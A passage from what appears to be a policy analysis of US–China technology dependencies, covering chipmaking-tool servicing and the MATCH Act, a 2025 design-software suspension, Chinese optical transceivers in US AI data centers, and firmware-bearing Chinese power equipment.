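The United States could make some use of open-source code against China, but it would be a poor substitute for a vendor's update channel. A contributor might need years to gain the maintainers' trust and could not control whether or when a particular cluster installed a malicious change. Linux and PyTorch run without contacting their developers, so there is no service to cut off. A backdoor traced to the U.S. government would also hurt American software companies as well as the projects.

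Beijing could attempt the same thing, and so could a smaller country or a well-organized criminal group. China's government also has ways to learn of flaws early. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source program used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not promptly telling the ministry too. The flaw left both American and Chinese companies open to attack, and they depended on the same volunteers to fix it.

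That makes open-source code mainly a shared weakness. A government can most easily direct withdrawal, which affects people and cooperation because the published code stays available. The finished packages on American download sites are the closest thing here to a vendor's channel. A Chinese AI company can largely close that channel by building PyTorch from the published code and keeping its own copies, which takes some engineering time but doesn't require replacing PyTorch.

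## Chipmaking machines and design software that need foreign support

A chip factory depends on the makers of its machines almost every day, whereas PyTorch keeps working if its foreign developers stop helping. SMIC, which is taking over production of Huawei's Ascend chips, uses Dutch, Japanese and American equipment on its most advanced lines. If the makers stopped servicing that equipment, China's existing AI clusters would not be affected at first, but the supply of new Chinese accelerators would shrink over the following months.

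### What a lithography machine needs after delivery

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon by shining light through a patterned plate and a lens. The best ones in Chinese factories are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines. Most come from the Dutch company ASML. ASML also makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print even finer lines, but the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

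Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose some layers of a 7-nanometer chip several times, and each exposure must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers. The lithography machine's lens warms up, its moving parts wear and its laser ages, so engineers have to keep measuring and correcting it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts.

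China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026).

### Who may service what now

In October 2022 the United States barred American companies and citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research can no longer service equipment in the factories that make these chips. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other staff continued to serve them.

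Dutch and Japanese rules restrict sales more than service. ASML's exports of immersion machines to China are only partly curbed (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron may service machines in advanced Chinese factories even if they could no longer sell the same models there. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's service licences lapse at the end of the year, but ChinaTalk's account suggests that much of the work has continued.

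American toolmakers resent this arrangement. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts complains in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that allied companies fill the gap when American ones have to leave. According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of an allied toolmaker's income.

### How fast output would fall

Supporters of a servicing ban often say it would work within about a year. ChinaTalk writes that "some experts" expect all the affected tools to be inoperable by then, but it doesn't name the experts or give failure rates. A much weaker claim, attributed to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that immersion machines would degrade significantly within about a year. A significantly degraded machine still makes chips, and ChinaTalk also says that Chinese factories "will not screech to a halt". The one-year figure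 seems best read as an informed guess about when the damage would become serious.

In 2018 American engineers left Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that was still setting up its first factory, and the project stalled. In 2022 American engineers also left YMTC, another memory-chip maker, which already had working production lines. YMTC kept operating and is now expanding its output, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. Losing support evidently does much less damage to a working factory than to an unfinished one. But YMTC lost only its American suppliers, so its experience may be a poor guide to the effect of losing ASML as well.

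To see how a slow decline would add up, suppose that a factory has 20 immersion machines, each available 90% of the time, and that availability drops by three percentage points a month after service ends.

| Time since service ended | Availability | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 90% | 100% |
| 6 months | 72% | 80% |
| 12 months | 54% | 60% |

Over the year, the factory loses about 20% of its normal output. Poor calibration would also spoil more chips. If the share of good chips fell from 60% to 50%, the factory would end the year making half as many good chips as it did at the start.

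The managers could respond by shutting down five machines and using their parts to keep the other 15 at 90%, which would hold output at 75% until those parts ran out. They could also reserve the best machines for AI chips, so that the losses fell on phone chips.

If Huawei's 2026 production matches Epoch AI's estimate, losing 20% of all output would mean about 300,000 fewer accelerators, though Huawei could offset part of the loss with dies it had already obtained from TSMC. Chips also take several months to produce and package, so the shortage would reach AI developers later than it reached the factory.

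### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close the gap between US and allied rules with the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), one of the three chip bills meant for the annual defense bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026, and a Senate version followed within a week.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) counts "updating software or firmware" as "servicing", along with work such as calibration, repair, diagnosis and training, whether done remotely or in person. ASML therefore couldn't avoid the rule by sending a software fix from the Netherlands instead of an engineer.

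The original bill named five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. It required officials to seek matching controls from allied governments and gave those governments 150 days to adopt them. If they didn't, Washington would require licences for servicing at the covered factories and refuse to grant them.

A revision later in April weakened several of these terms. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a draft, writes that the first version had alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad. The revision dropped countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, but kept them on immersion lithography machines.

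| Term | Introduced on 2 April | Revision offered in late April | Defense bill, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | CXMT, SMIC, YMTC | Not reported |
| Servicing at covered factories | Needs a licence, which officials must refuse | Needs a licence, which officials may grant | Needs US permission |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
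| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Deadline if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 | 30 May 2027 | 28 August 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

The middle column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). BillTrack50 records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended that text again before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. This later change might explain why the deadline is back to 150 days in December's reports, which come from Faisal, who partly relays Bloomberg. The reports could also have repeated the original figure by mistake.

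The April revision does not name Huawei, but the omission matters less than it seems to because the revision still covers every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment and any factory in China that makes advanced chips, unless a foreign company already owns and runs the factory. That exception also addresses the concern in The Next Web's article that Samsung and SK Hynix could lose servicing at their plants in China.

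The change from refusal to licensing matters more, because it would let a president adjust how much support to withdraw. Officials could let ASML carry out routine safety work at SMIC while refusing anything that raised output, or approve everything during trade talks and nothing in a crisis. The revision is vague about how strict officials should be. Under it, they would certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the same standard for American and allied companies or the presumption of denial in the preceding clause.

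ChinaTalk says the bill would set export controls almost in stone. The April text would expire after five years.

On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad. Gallego said that if Congress can't amend it in time, it may be left out of the defense bill and postponed until 2027.

### Could China service the machines itself?

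Many of the people who service these machines are already Chinese. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally, and the industry often uses subcontractors. If the companies left, factories could hire the same engineers at higher salaries. But some specialized work still requires staff from the Netherlands, and former employees would lose access to ASML's latest software and to the people who designed the machines.

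Parts are a bigger problem. The excimer laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether those two companies could keep supplying Chinese factories. The April revision looks clearer because, once the allied deadline passed, it would ban exports to the covered factories of any item that Washington can bring under its export rules. That includes foreign products with any controlled American content.

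China has its own laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, and unauthorized suppliers sell copies of many other parts. Factories can also stockpile spares, and one that started when the bill appeared would have had almost 14 months to do so by 30 May 2027. Stockpiling works best for parts that wear out at a predictable rate. It helps less when a lens is damaged, because few factories would keep a spare and only a handful of companies in the world could make one.

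Opponents also argue that cutting off service would push Chinese factories to buy Chinese machines. That is most plausible for etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material. ChinaTalk judges the Chinese versions to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though their makers would struggle to replace whole fleets quickly. The bill might speed up a shift that Beijing had already begun. The Next Web reports that Beijing has told chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers and wants China to be 80% self-sufficient in chips by 2030.

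Lithography machines are much harder to replace. Chiu writes that leading Chinese chipmakers may receive a domestically built immersion machine later in 2026, but that such machines are not ready for production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made a working chip with it.

Chiu reverses the substitution argument, contending that allied and American servicing is speeding up China's development of its own lithography machines. This makes some sense, because a factory with well-maintained ASML machines can keep earning money and training engineers while it tests a Chinese one. But the factory also has less reason to buy the Chinese machine while ASML's works well. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the Chinese machine is to being usable. If it is still several years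 away, withdrawing service now would greatly reduce China's chip output in the meantime. If it is nearly ready, the United States would be giving up ASML's remaining influence in exchange for a short delay.

### Allied resistance

None of this would work without ASML, and the Dutch government opposes the US MATCH bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands aimed to stop it from passing (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against the bill in Washington in the second week of December.

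The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026 even without the bill. They also object on principle to an American law that governs a Dutch company's work in China. The bill would rely on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign products made with its technology. If ASML defied the rule, Washington could fine it or cut off the American components it needs to build its machines.

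ChinaTalk compares this with 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from helping build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan backed down within months. ChinaTalk considers a repeat unlikely. American officials have negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years, and the Dutch and Japanese have tacitly accepted American enforcement when smugglers move banned tools through other countries. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens companies' profits.

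These distinctions are fair, but allies who would tolerate the rule might still not cooperate fully. A Dutch government that felt bullied could formally comply but put little effort into checking what ASML's former subcontractors were doing.

ASML could also face penalties in China. In April 2026 Beijing issued regulations that authorize legal action against companies it considers harmful to Chinese supply chains, so a toolmaker that obeyed Washington might break Chinese rules. China's commerce ministry also threatened "necessary measures" over the bill. China controls exports of rare earths, which many foreign manufacturers need.

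### Reports of a remote off switch

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. It cited unnamed sources who said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. The companies declined to comment.

The report was about EUV machines, which China doesn't have. There is no comparable report about the DUV machines in Chinese factories, and a factory that feared a hidden switch could keep its machines offline. The long fight in Congress over servicing is only weak evidence that the US government isn't counting on such a switch, because officials who knew of one would want to keep it secret for use in a war.

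Even in Taiwan, an off switch may matter less than the factories' everyday dependence on foreign suppliers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable because they rely on real-time connections with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts and software. An army that captured a machine could be unable to run it for long, even if nobody had switched it off.

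### The 2025 suspension of chip-design software

Chip designers also need foreign support. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange them and check that a factory can make the chip. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German company Siemens sell most of this software in China.

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to supply chip design software to China. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths.

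During those weeks Chinese customers couldn't buy new licences and lost access to updates and technical support. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. Siemens blocked Chinese customers from some of its software. But programs customers had already installed generally kept working, because design software usually checks its licence with a server on the customer's own premises.

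The harm from a longer suspension would have depended largely on when each company's licence expired. A company that bought a three-year licence in June 2024 could have kept designing chips with the same version until June 2027. One whose licence expired in June 2025 would have had to stop, find another tool or use the software illegally. The six-week suspension was too short to show many of these effects, since a complex chip takes a year or more to design.

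Huawei is a better test of a long cut-off. It lost normal access to American design software after the 2019 restrictions but has since released several generations of Ascend chips. It has worked on its own tools with Chinese partners and may also have kept using older versions of foreign software. Smaller companies would find that much harder because they have fewer engineers to write or repair design tools.

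The Chinese companies most exposed to a new suspension are probably those that have their chips made at TSMC, where each new manufacturing process requires recent design software and matching data from the factory. Designers who use SMIC can manage with older versions for longer, because SMIC's processes change more slowly without EUV machines. American controls on lithography have therefore made American control over design software somewhat less useful. Neither type of control affects finished chips, which don't depend on the software used to design them.

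## Chinese optical transceivers in US data centers

American data centers also depend on Chinese suppliers, most clearly for optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that connect a cluster's machines by fiber. Two Chinese companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, dominate the market for the fast modules that AI clusters use. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US government was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers. By early December the government did not appear to have issued the ban.

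### What the module does

The accelerators in a training cluster constantly exchange results. Copper wires can carry this data within a rack, but at the speeds required they work only over a few meters. Over longer distances, the data travels through optical fiber, with a transceiver plugged into a switch or network card at each end. One transceiver turns the electrical signals into pulses of laser light, and the other turns them back.

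The Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) estimates that a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems uses nearly 18,500 optical transceivers and that a typical AI data center uses millions. A site would need more than 50 such clusters to reach one million, so the estimate of millions probably fits only the very largest sites.

A fast module contains lasers, light detectors, a digital signal processor (DSP) that cleans up the signal, and a microcontroller. The microcontroller's firmware sets the lasers' power, monitors temperature and voltage, and reports to the switch. The DSP usually has its own firmware. A small permanent memory stores the maker's name, the model and the serial number.

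The module has no internet address, and it cannot read an accelerator's memory or run programs on a server. The switch manages it over a slow connection separate from the data path. The module could affect the switch's software only if that software had a flaw. But all data crossing the link passes through the module.

### Who updates the firmware

Most fast modules follow an industry standard called CMIS, which describes how to replace their firmware. The switch or server sends the new version in blocks over the management connection. Many modules can hold two versions, so they keep running the old one during the transfer and can go back to it if the new one fails. Changing versions may briefly interrupt the link. Makers choose their own file format under the standard, and they may differ in how strictly their modules check that an update is genuine.

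Large cloud companies often buy modules and get firmware directly from the manufacturer. Other customers buy modules branded by an equipment company such as Nvidia or Cisco, which tests the firmware and passes it on. Either way, the customer decides whether to install an update, and the manufacturer cannot push one because the module never contacts the manufacturer. Many modules probably keep their factory firmware for life, since operators have little reason to disturb a working link.

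However, refusing updates protects the customer less than it would with an accelerator, because a growing data center takes in thousands of new modules a year, each with whatever firmware the maker loaded at the factory. The customer can read a module's firmware version, but the module itself reports it, so this is not an independent check.

### Stopping a link and reading one

Firmware controls the laser, so harmful firmware could in principle switch it off or weaken the signal until errors slow the link, without any extra hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3, ordinary problems with switches and cables interrupted the work 35 times in 54 days. If thousands of modules failed together, the job would stop until engineers had found the cause and replaced the modules. It could then resume from its last saved state.

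Reading the traffic is much harder. If the customer encrypts its data, the network card, switch or software does so before the data reaches the transceiver, which never has the key. Large cloud companies generally encrypt traffic between buildings. Inside a building, they often leave traffic between accelerators unencrypted to save time, so a transceiver there may carry readable pieces of a model in training.

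Even then, the module would have to get the data out. An 800G module carries 800 billion bits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. If it had 4 megabytes of spare memory, it would fill that memory in 40 microseconds:

4 megabytes ÷ 100,000 megabytes per second = 0.00004 seconds

It could therefore keep only tiny samples, and would have to send them out through the customer's switches and firewalls. The microcontroller also doesn't normally handle the data stream, which goes through the DSP. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* calls the motives for the ban murky because it is "not very easy" to steal data this way. It seems even harder than that phrase suggests.

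According to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, the draft ban's stated aim is to stop Chinese firms from stealing data or planting malicious software in American facilities. The risk of disruption would be a better reason for the ban, since a module needs much less capability to cause disruption than to do either of those things.

### How much of the supply is Chinese

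The usual figures come from two research firms: Counterpoint Research, whose *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates shares of the whole market, and LightCounting, whose figures for the fastest modules are reported by The Next Web. Wallstreetcn's Chinese commentary *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* also gives Chinese makers' combined share of the high-speed market.

| Share | Source | What it measures |
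|---|---|---|
| Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research | Chinese makers' share of transceivers supplied worldwide, by number |
| About 60% | Counterpoint Research | Chinese makers' share of world revenue from data transceivers |
| About 27% | Counterpoint Research | Innolight's share of world revenue from data center transceivers |
| Over 60% | LightCounting, via The Next Web | Innolight and Eoptolink's share of the world market at 800G and above |
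| Over 70% | Wallstreetcn | All Chinese makers' share of shipments of high-speed modules such as 800G and 1.6T |

If the first two figures cover the same products, Chinese modules sell on average for about a quarter less than competitors' modules. Coherent, the largest American supplier, has about 17% of revenue, and Lumentum has about 6%.

The Chinese share of optical modules in American AI clusters is probably at least as high as the world figures indicate, though none of these figures measures the modules in use in the United States. Innolight earned about 12 billion yuan there in the first quarter of 2026, or 61.7% of its revenue, and US cloud companies are the main buyers of fast modules.

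Many of the modules are assembled outside China. Counterpoint Research reports that Innolight and Eoptolink have automated production lines in Thailand, where they often assemble and test modules for US customers. Wallstreetcn also reports production in Malaysia, and says that by 2025 the leading suppliers' factories outside China could meet American demand on their own. This would protect their customers if China closed its ports, but it would not reduce the suppliers' reach into US data centers, because the same company writes the firmware wherever it assembles the module.

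### American chips inside the modules

Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fast DSPs from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. They also buy lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint Research.

The American DSP makes spying modestly harder, because a Chinese module maker that wanted to change how the data stream is handled would have to work around a chip it did not design. The DSP does not protect against sabotage, since turning off a laser doesn't involve it.

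These parts also give Washington a way to retaliate. If Beijing stopped transceiver exports, the US government could stop Broadcom and Marvell from selling DSPs to Innolight, which would then struggle to make fast modules for anyone. Beijing could respond by restricting indium phosphide, which many lasers need and China supplies in quantity. One equipment vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers come through China. This seems to conflict with Counterpoint's list of American and Japanese suppliers, unless the vendor meant that other companies' lasers pass through Chinese factories on their way to customers.

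### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

US officials first acted against the two firms through the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, which is required by Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. In October 2025 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg wrote to the congressional defense committees recommending eight additions, including Innolight and Eoptolink.

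The Pentagon added Innolight to its new list, published on 8 June 2026. The list names 188 entities, and a number of the companies rejected the military-linked label, according to *WuXi AppTec sues US Defense Department over ‘wrongful’ military-linked designation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Press accounts of the transceiver dispute do not mention a listing for Eoptolink.

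A Pentagon listing does not stop private American companies from buying Innolight's modules. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that a listing bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from late June 2026, and from buying their products through third parties from 2027. Under the second restriction, cloud companies that work for the Pentagon might have to keep Innolight's modules out of the systems they provide. AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting* reports that the list has few immediate legal effects for many companies but could be a first step towards harsher measures.

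The list is weak evidence that a company's products are dangerous, because the Pentagon lists companies for their ties to the Chinese military. It can also get those ties wrong. In November 2026 it removed WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, under a court order. A judge had found that officials confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). That mistake is not evidence for or against Innolight, whose case would depend on its own ownership and customers.

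### The FCC's Covered List

The reported import ban would use a stronger tool, the Covered List kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. The list names equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them, and the FCC refuses approval to anything on the list. The FCC cannot add to the list on its own initiative.

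The list originally named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones. It added consumer routers in March 2026, and robots and some power inverters in July. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that these newer entries depend on where a company makes a product, so American brands that manufacture abroad need an exemption too.

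Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day. Three industry officials told Politico that the administration might use the FCC's Covered List (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). *US curbs on Chinese optical modules cloud Taiwan suppliers* (Han, 2026) reported that officials aimed to publish the rules and bring them into force in 2026.

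Under the FCC's present rules, listing companies would likely have very different effects from listing a category, as the table shows.

| Product | If the list named Innolight and Eoptolink | If the list covered foreign-made transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| New Innolight model from Thailand | Barred | Barred without an exemption |
| New Coherent model made abroad | Allowed | Barred without an exemption |
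| New Innolight model from a future US factory | Barred | Allowed with enough American content |
| New switch with an Innolight module built in | Probably barred | Not barred by the component rule |
| Module already in a data center | Customer may keep using it | Customer may keep using it |

The first approach targets the control a maker may have over its products, and the second targets dependence on foreign factories. If officials mainly fear harmful firmware, a category ban would block many products from companies they trust, and it could still allow an Innolight module with Chinese firmware if Innolight built it in Texas.

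Neither approach would cut off updates to modules already in use. Under the FCC's rules, an approved product can lose its approval if it is changed after its type goes on the Covered List. The agency waived this rule for software and firmware updates to drones and routers, and the waivers now run until 2029. Arnold & Porter reports similar waivers for the other categories. The FCC evidently judged that millions of unpatched routers would be worse than continued updates from their makers. The case for such a waiver is weaker for transceivers, which are not exposed to the internet and seldom need security fixes.

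### The September rule

In September several publications reported that the FCC had left Chinese optical transceivers out of its final rule on equipment approvals. They included Lee and Cheng (2026), *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, and Kwon (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, a Korean report citing the South China Morning Post.

The FCC had adopted this rule on 22 July, 13 days before Reuters reported on the separate draft ban, but the government's official journal did not publish the rule until September. Its publication is therefore poor evidence that the administration had changed its mind about transceivers.

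The rule, set out in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), closes a gap in the Covered List. Huawei already could not get approval for a new router, but another company generally could get approval for one with a Huawei chip inside. The FCC now refuses new devices that contain a listed company's "logic-bearing hardware components" if it would refuse the same device from that company. The definition covers nearly any digital part that runs faster than 9,000 cycles a second, which a transceiver easily does. The rule does not cover Innolight's and Eoptolink's modules because neither company is on the Covered List. If the government added them, the rule would apply to their modules without further rulemaking.

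The rule took effect on 13 October, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It covers only hardware. The FCC declined to ban software and firmware from listed companies, citing a lack of support in the comments it received and the difficulty of enforcement, but it is still considering such a ban.

On 25 September a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). The bill would not apply to commercial AI clusters.

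### The security case and the cost of a ban

The FCC makes its security argument about digital components in general. These components run firmware that isn't visible to antivirus programs, and they can accept updates or "activate dormant code in the future". Buyers often don't know who made them. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, scholars at the Hudson Institute, told the agency that these risks were especially pronounced in data centers, and they named transceivers among the parts an attacker could exploit.

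Much of this applies better to other components than to transceivers. The FCC agrees that the danger depends on what a component does and what it can access. A compromised management controller could take over a server, while a compromised transceiver is limited mainly to its own link. The agency also points to AcidRain, a program that wiped satellite modems in 2022. It shows that an attacker can disable many communications devices at once, but researchers linked the attack to Russia, and the modems' maker had no part in it.

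There is no public case of a Chinese maker tampering with a transceiver, and the FCC cites none in its argument for the rule. The argument for a ban therefore rests on what makers could do, as the American argument against Kaspersky did. Few customers examine module firmware closely, so the absence of a public case is only moderately reassuring.

Counterpoint Research judges that if Chinese transceivers were banned, Western suppliers could not replace Innolight and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, and that shortages could delay new clusters by several quarters. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network that setting up manufacturing in America would take two to three years even if rushed, and that moving the whole supply chain would take perhaps five to ten. One said customers expected to pay 5–7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected closer to 25%.

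A delay would cost a cluster's owner more than the higher prices would. Suppose a $500 million cluster loses its value evenly over five years. If it sits idle for six months for lack of transceivers, its owner loses $50 million. If modules cost $1,000 each, which is a guess, 18,500 of them would cost $18.5 million, and even a 25% premium on all of them would add less than $5 million.

One of the vendors predicted that a ban would "effectively halt progress" on American data centers. That seems exaggerated, because Reuters described a ban on new models only. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies can usually still import models approved before a listing. Cloud companies could then keep buying today's 800G modules, and the shortage would affect newer, faster ones. The government could also grant exemptions, as it has for some drones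 and routers.

Both vendors suspected that the real aim was to remove a chokepoint. This is a stronger reason for a ban than data theft, since Beijing could cut off supplies without tampering with anything. But a sudden ban would cause the shortage it was meant to prevent, while a gradual one would leave the US dependent for a few more years as Coherent and others expanded.

New designs may also change who supplies the firmware. Nvidia and Broadcom are developing co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, so the switch maker would control the optical firmware. Another design, near-packaged optics, keeps the optical unit separate. Wallstreetcn reports that in April Google ordered 12 million such units, 60% from Innolight and 40% from Eoptolink. If the report is correct, Google's next clusters will depend on the same two companies.

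### The four conditions in an American cluster

Imagine a cloud company in Ohio whose cluster has 18,500 transceivers, 60% of them from Innolight and Eoptolink. A link fails if either of its two modules does. If engineers mixed the brands at random, the share of links with at least one module from these two companies would be

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

If they always put the same brand at both ends, it would be 60%. The company can therefore reduce its exposure considerably without replacing any modules.

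The first condition for alteration holds because the modules are in use. The third probably does too, since a module would accept its own maker's firmware. Delivery depends on the route, because the Ohio company can refuse an update but can't avoid the firmware already installed in new modules unless it stops buying them.

Innolight could hide a deliberate fault more easily than Nvidia in one respect, because it knows its customers and could prepare a special batch for one of them, whereas Nvidia can't tell who downloads a driver from a mirror. The customer's engineers would test samples before installing the rest, which would expose a fault that showed immediately but probably not a dormant one. If the fault were discovered, Innolight could lose the American customers who provide most of its revenue. Beijing might accept that loss in a war, but hardly for a minor disruption.

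Innolight couldn't switch the modules off remotely, because they don't connect to the company. An off switch hidden in the firmware, triggered by a date or by something the module could detect, would count as alteration.

Withdrawing updates would barely affect the cluster, since a working module rarely needs them. A halt in sales would have a larger effect, mostly on the company's plans to expand. If 2% of the cluster's 18,500 modules failed each year, it would need 370 replacements, and a stock of 1,000 spares would last more than two and a half years. A second cluster of the same size would need another 18,500 modules before it could open.

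## Chinese power equipment behind US data centers

Some power equipment sends data to its maker's servers every few minutes, whereas an optical transceiver never contacts its maker once it is in a data center. American data centers depend on a lot of Chinese-made electrical equipment, both on site and in the power plants that supply them, though much of it contains no software.

### Which equipment takes updates

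Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. Transformers lower it, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply and cuts off faulty sections. If the supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the servers on batteries for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Some sites also have solar panels or a large battery system, which produce direct current and so need inverters to turn it into the alternating current the grid uses.

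| Equipment | Software and connections | Reach it gives the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter | Firmware, usually with remote monitoring | Can change settings, update firmware or switch it off, if connected |
| Battery system | None in the cells; firmware in the management system and inverter | Same as an inverter, but only through the controls |
| UPS | Firmware, often with a network card | Depends on whether the owner lets the maker connect |
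| Switchgear | None in basic breakers; firmware in digital protection devices | Little, unless the controls are digital and networked |
| Transformer | Usually none; sensors and monitoring software on some newer models | Usually none |
| Cables and separate battery cells | None | None |

An American company can buy Chinese cells and build a battery system around its own controls, which leaves the cell maker no way to reach the system. Conversely, some Chinese products carry another company's brand. Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2025) write in *Securing the Modern Grid*, a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, that this practice hides where equipment comes from. The laboratory also found Chinese-made components in the great majority of the power conversion systems that California has approved, but its count doesn't separate parts that run firmware from parts that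 don't.

Chinese transformers have attracted more alarm than the evidence supports. Culler and colleagues write that someone discovered "backdoor electronics" in them, but their only source is a 2021 journal article. Newer transformers do have networked sensors for temperature and voltage, and false readings could hide a developing fault. A worried owner can disconnect the sensors and still use the transformer.

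### Who can connect to an inverter

A home inverter typically sends its readings to the maker's cloud service. The owner and the installer see them in an app, and the maker can send new settings or firmware back through the same service. The owner may never have agreed to a particular update or known about it.

A large solar or battery plant usually has its own control system, which sends commands to all the inverters. The plant's operator runs it, often from a distant control room, and the equipment maker may also connect to diagnose faults and update firmware. Culler and colleagues list utilities, developers, equipment makers and outside service companies among those who need some access, so the owner must consider the security of several firms. Utilities typically install firewalls that stop inverters from communicating directly with China, according to a Reuters story that TechCentral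 carried in May 2025.

A data center's owner can be even stricter by putting its power equipment on a separate network, letting the maker see readings but not send commands, and opening a connection only during repairs. Faults would take longer to diagnose, and the maker might object under its service contract.

### The undocumented radios

All these precautions depend on the owner knowing about every connection. The same Reuters story reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of its two unnamed sources said that over nine months, experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A working radio could let someone communicate with an inverter without passing through the owner's firewall.

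The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined, and it described no case of anyone using a radio to control an inverter. The US Energy Department did not confirm the discoveries. It said that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that undocumented functions may have no malicious purpose. A manufacturer might put the same circuit board in every model and leave the radio unused in some of them. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing" China's achievements.

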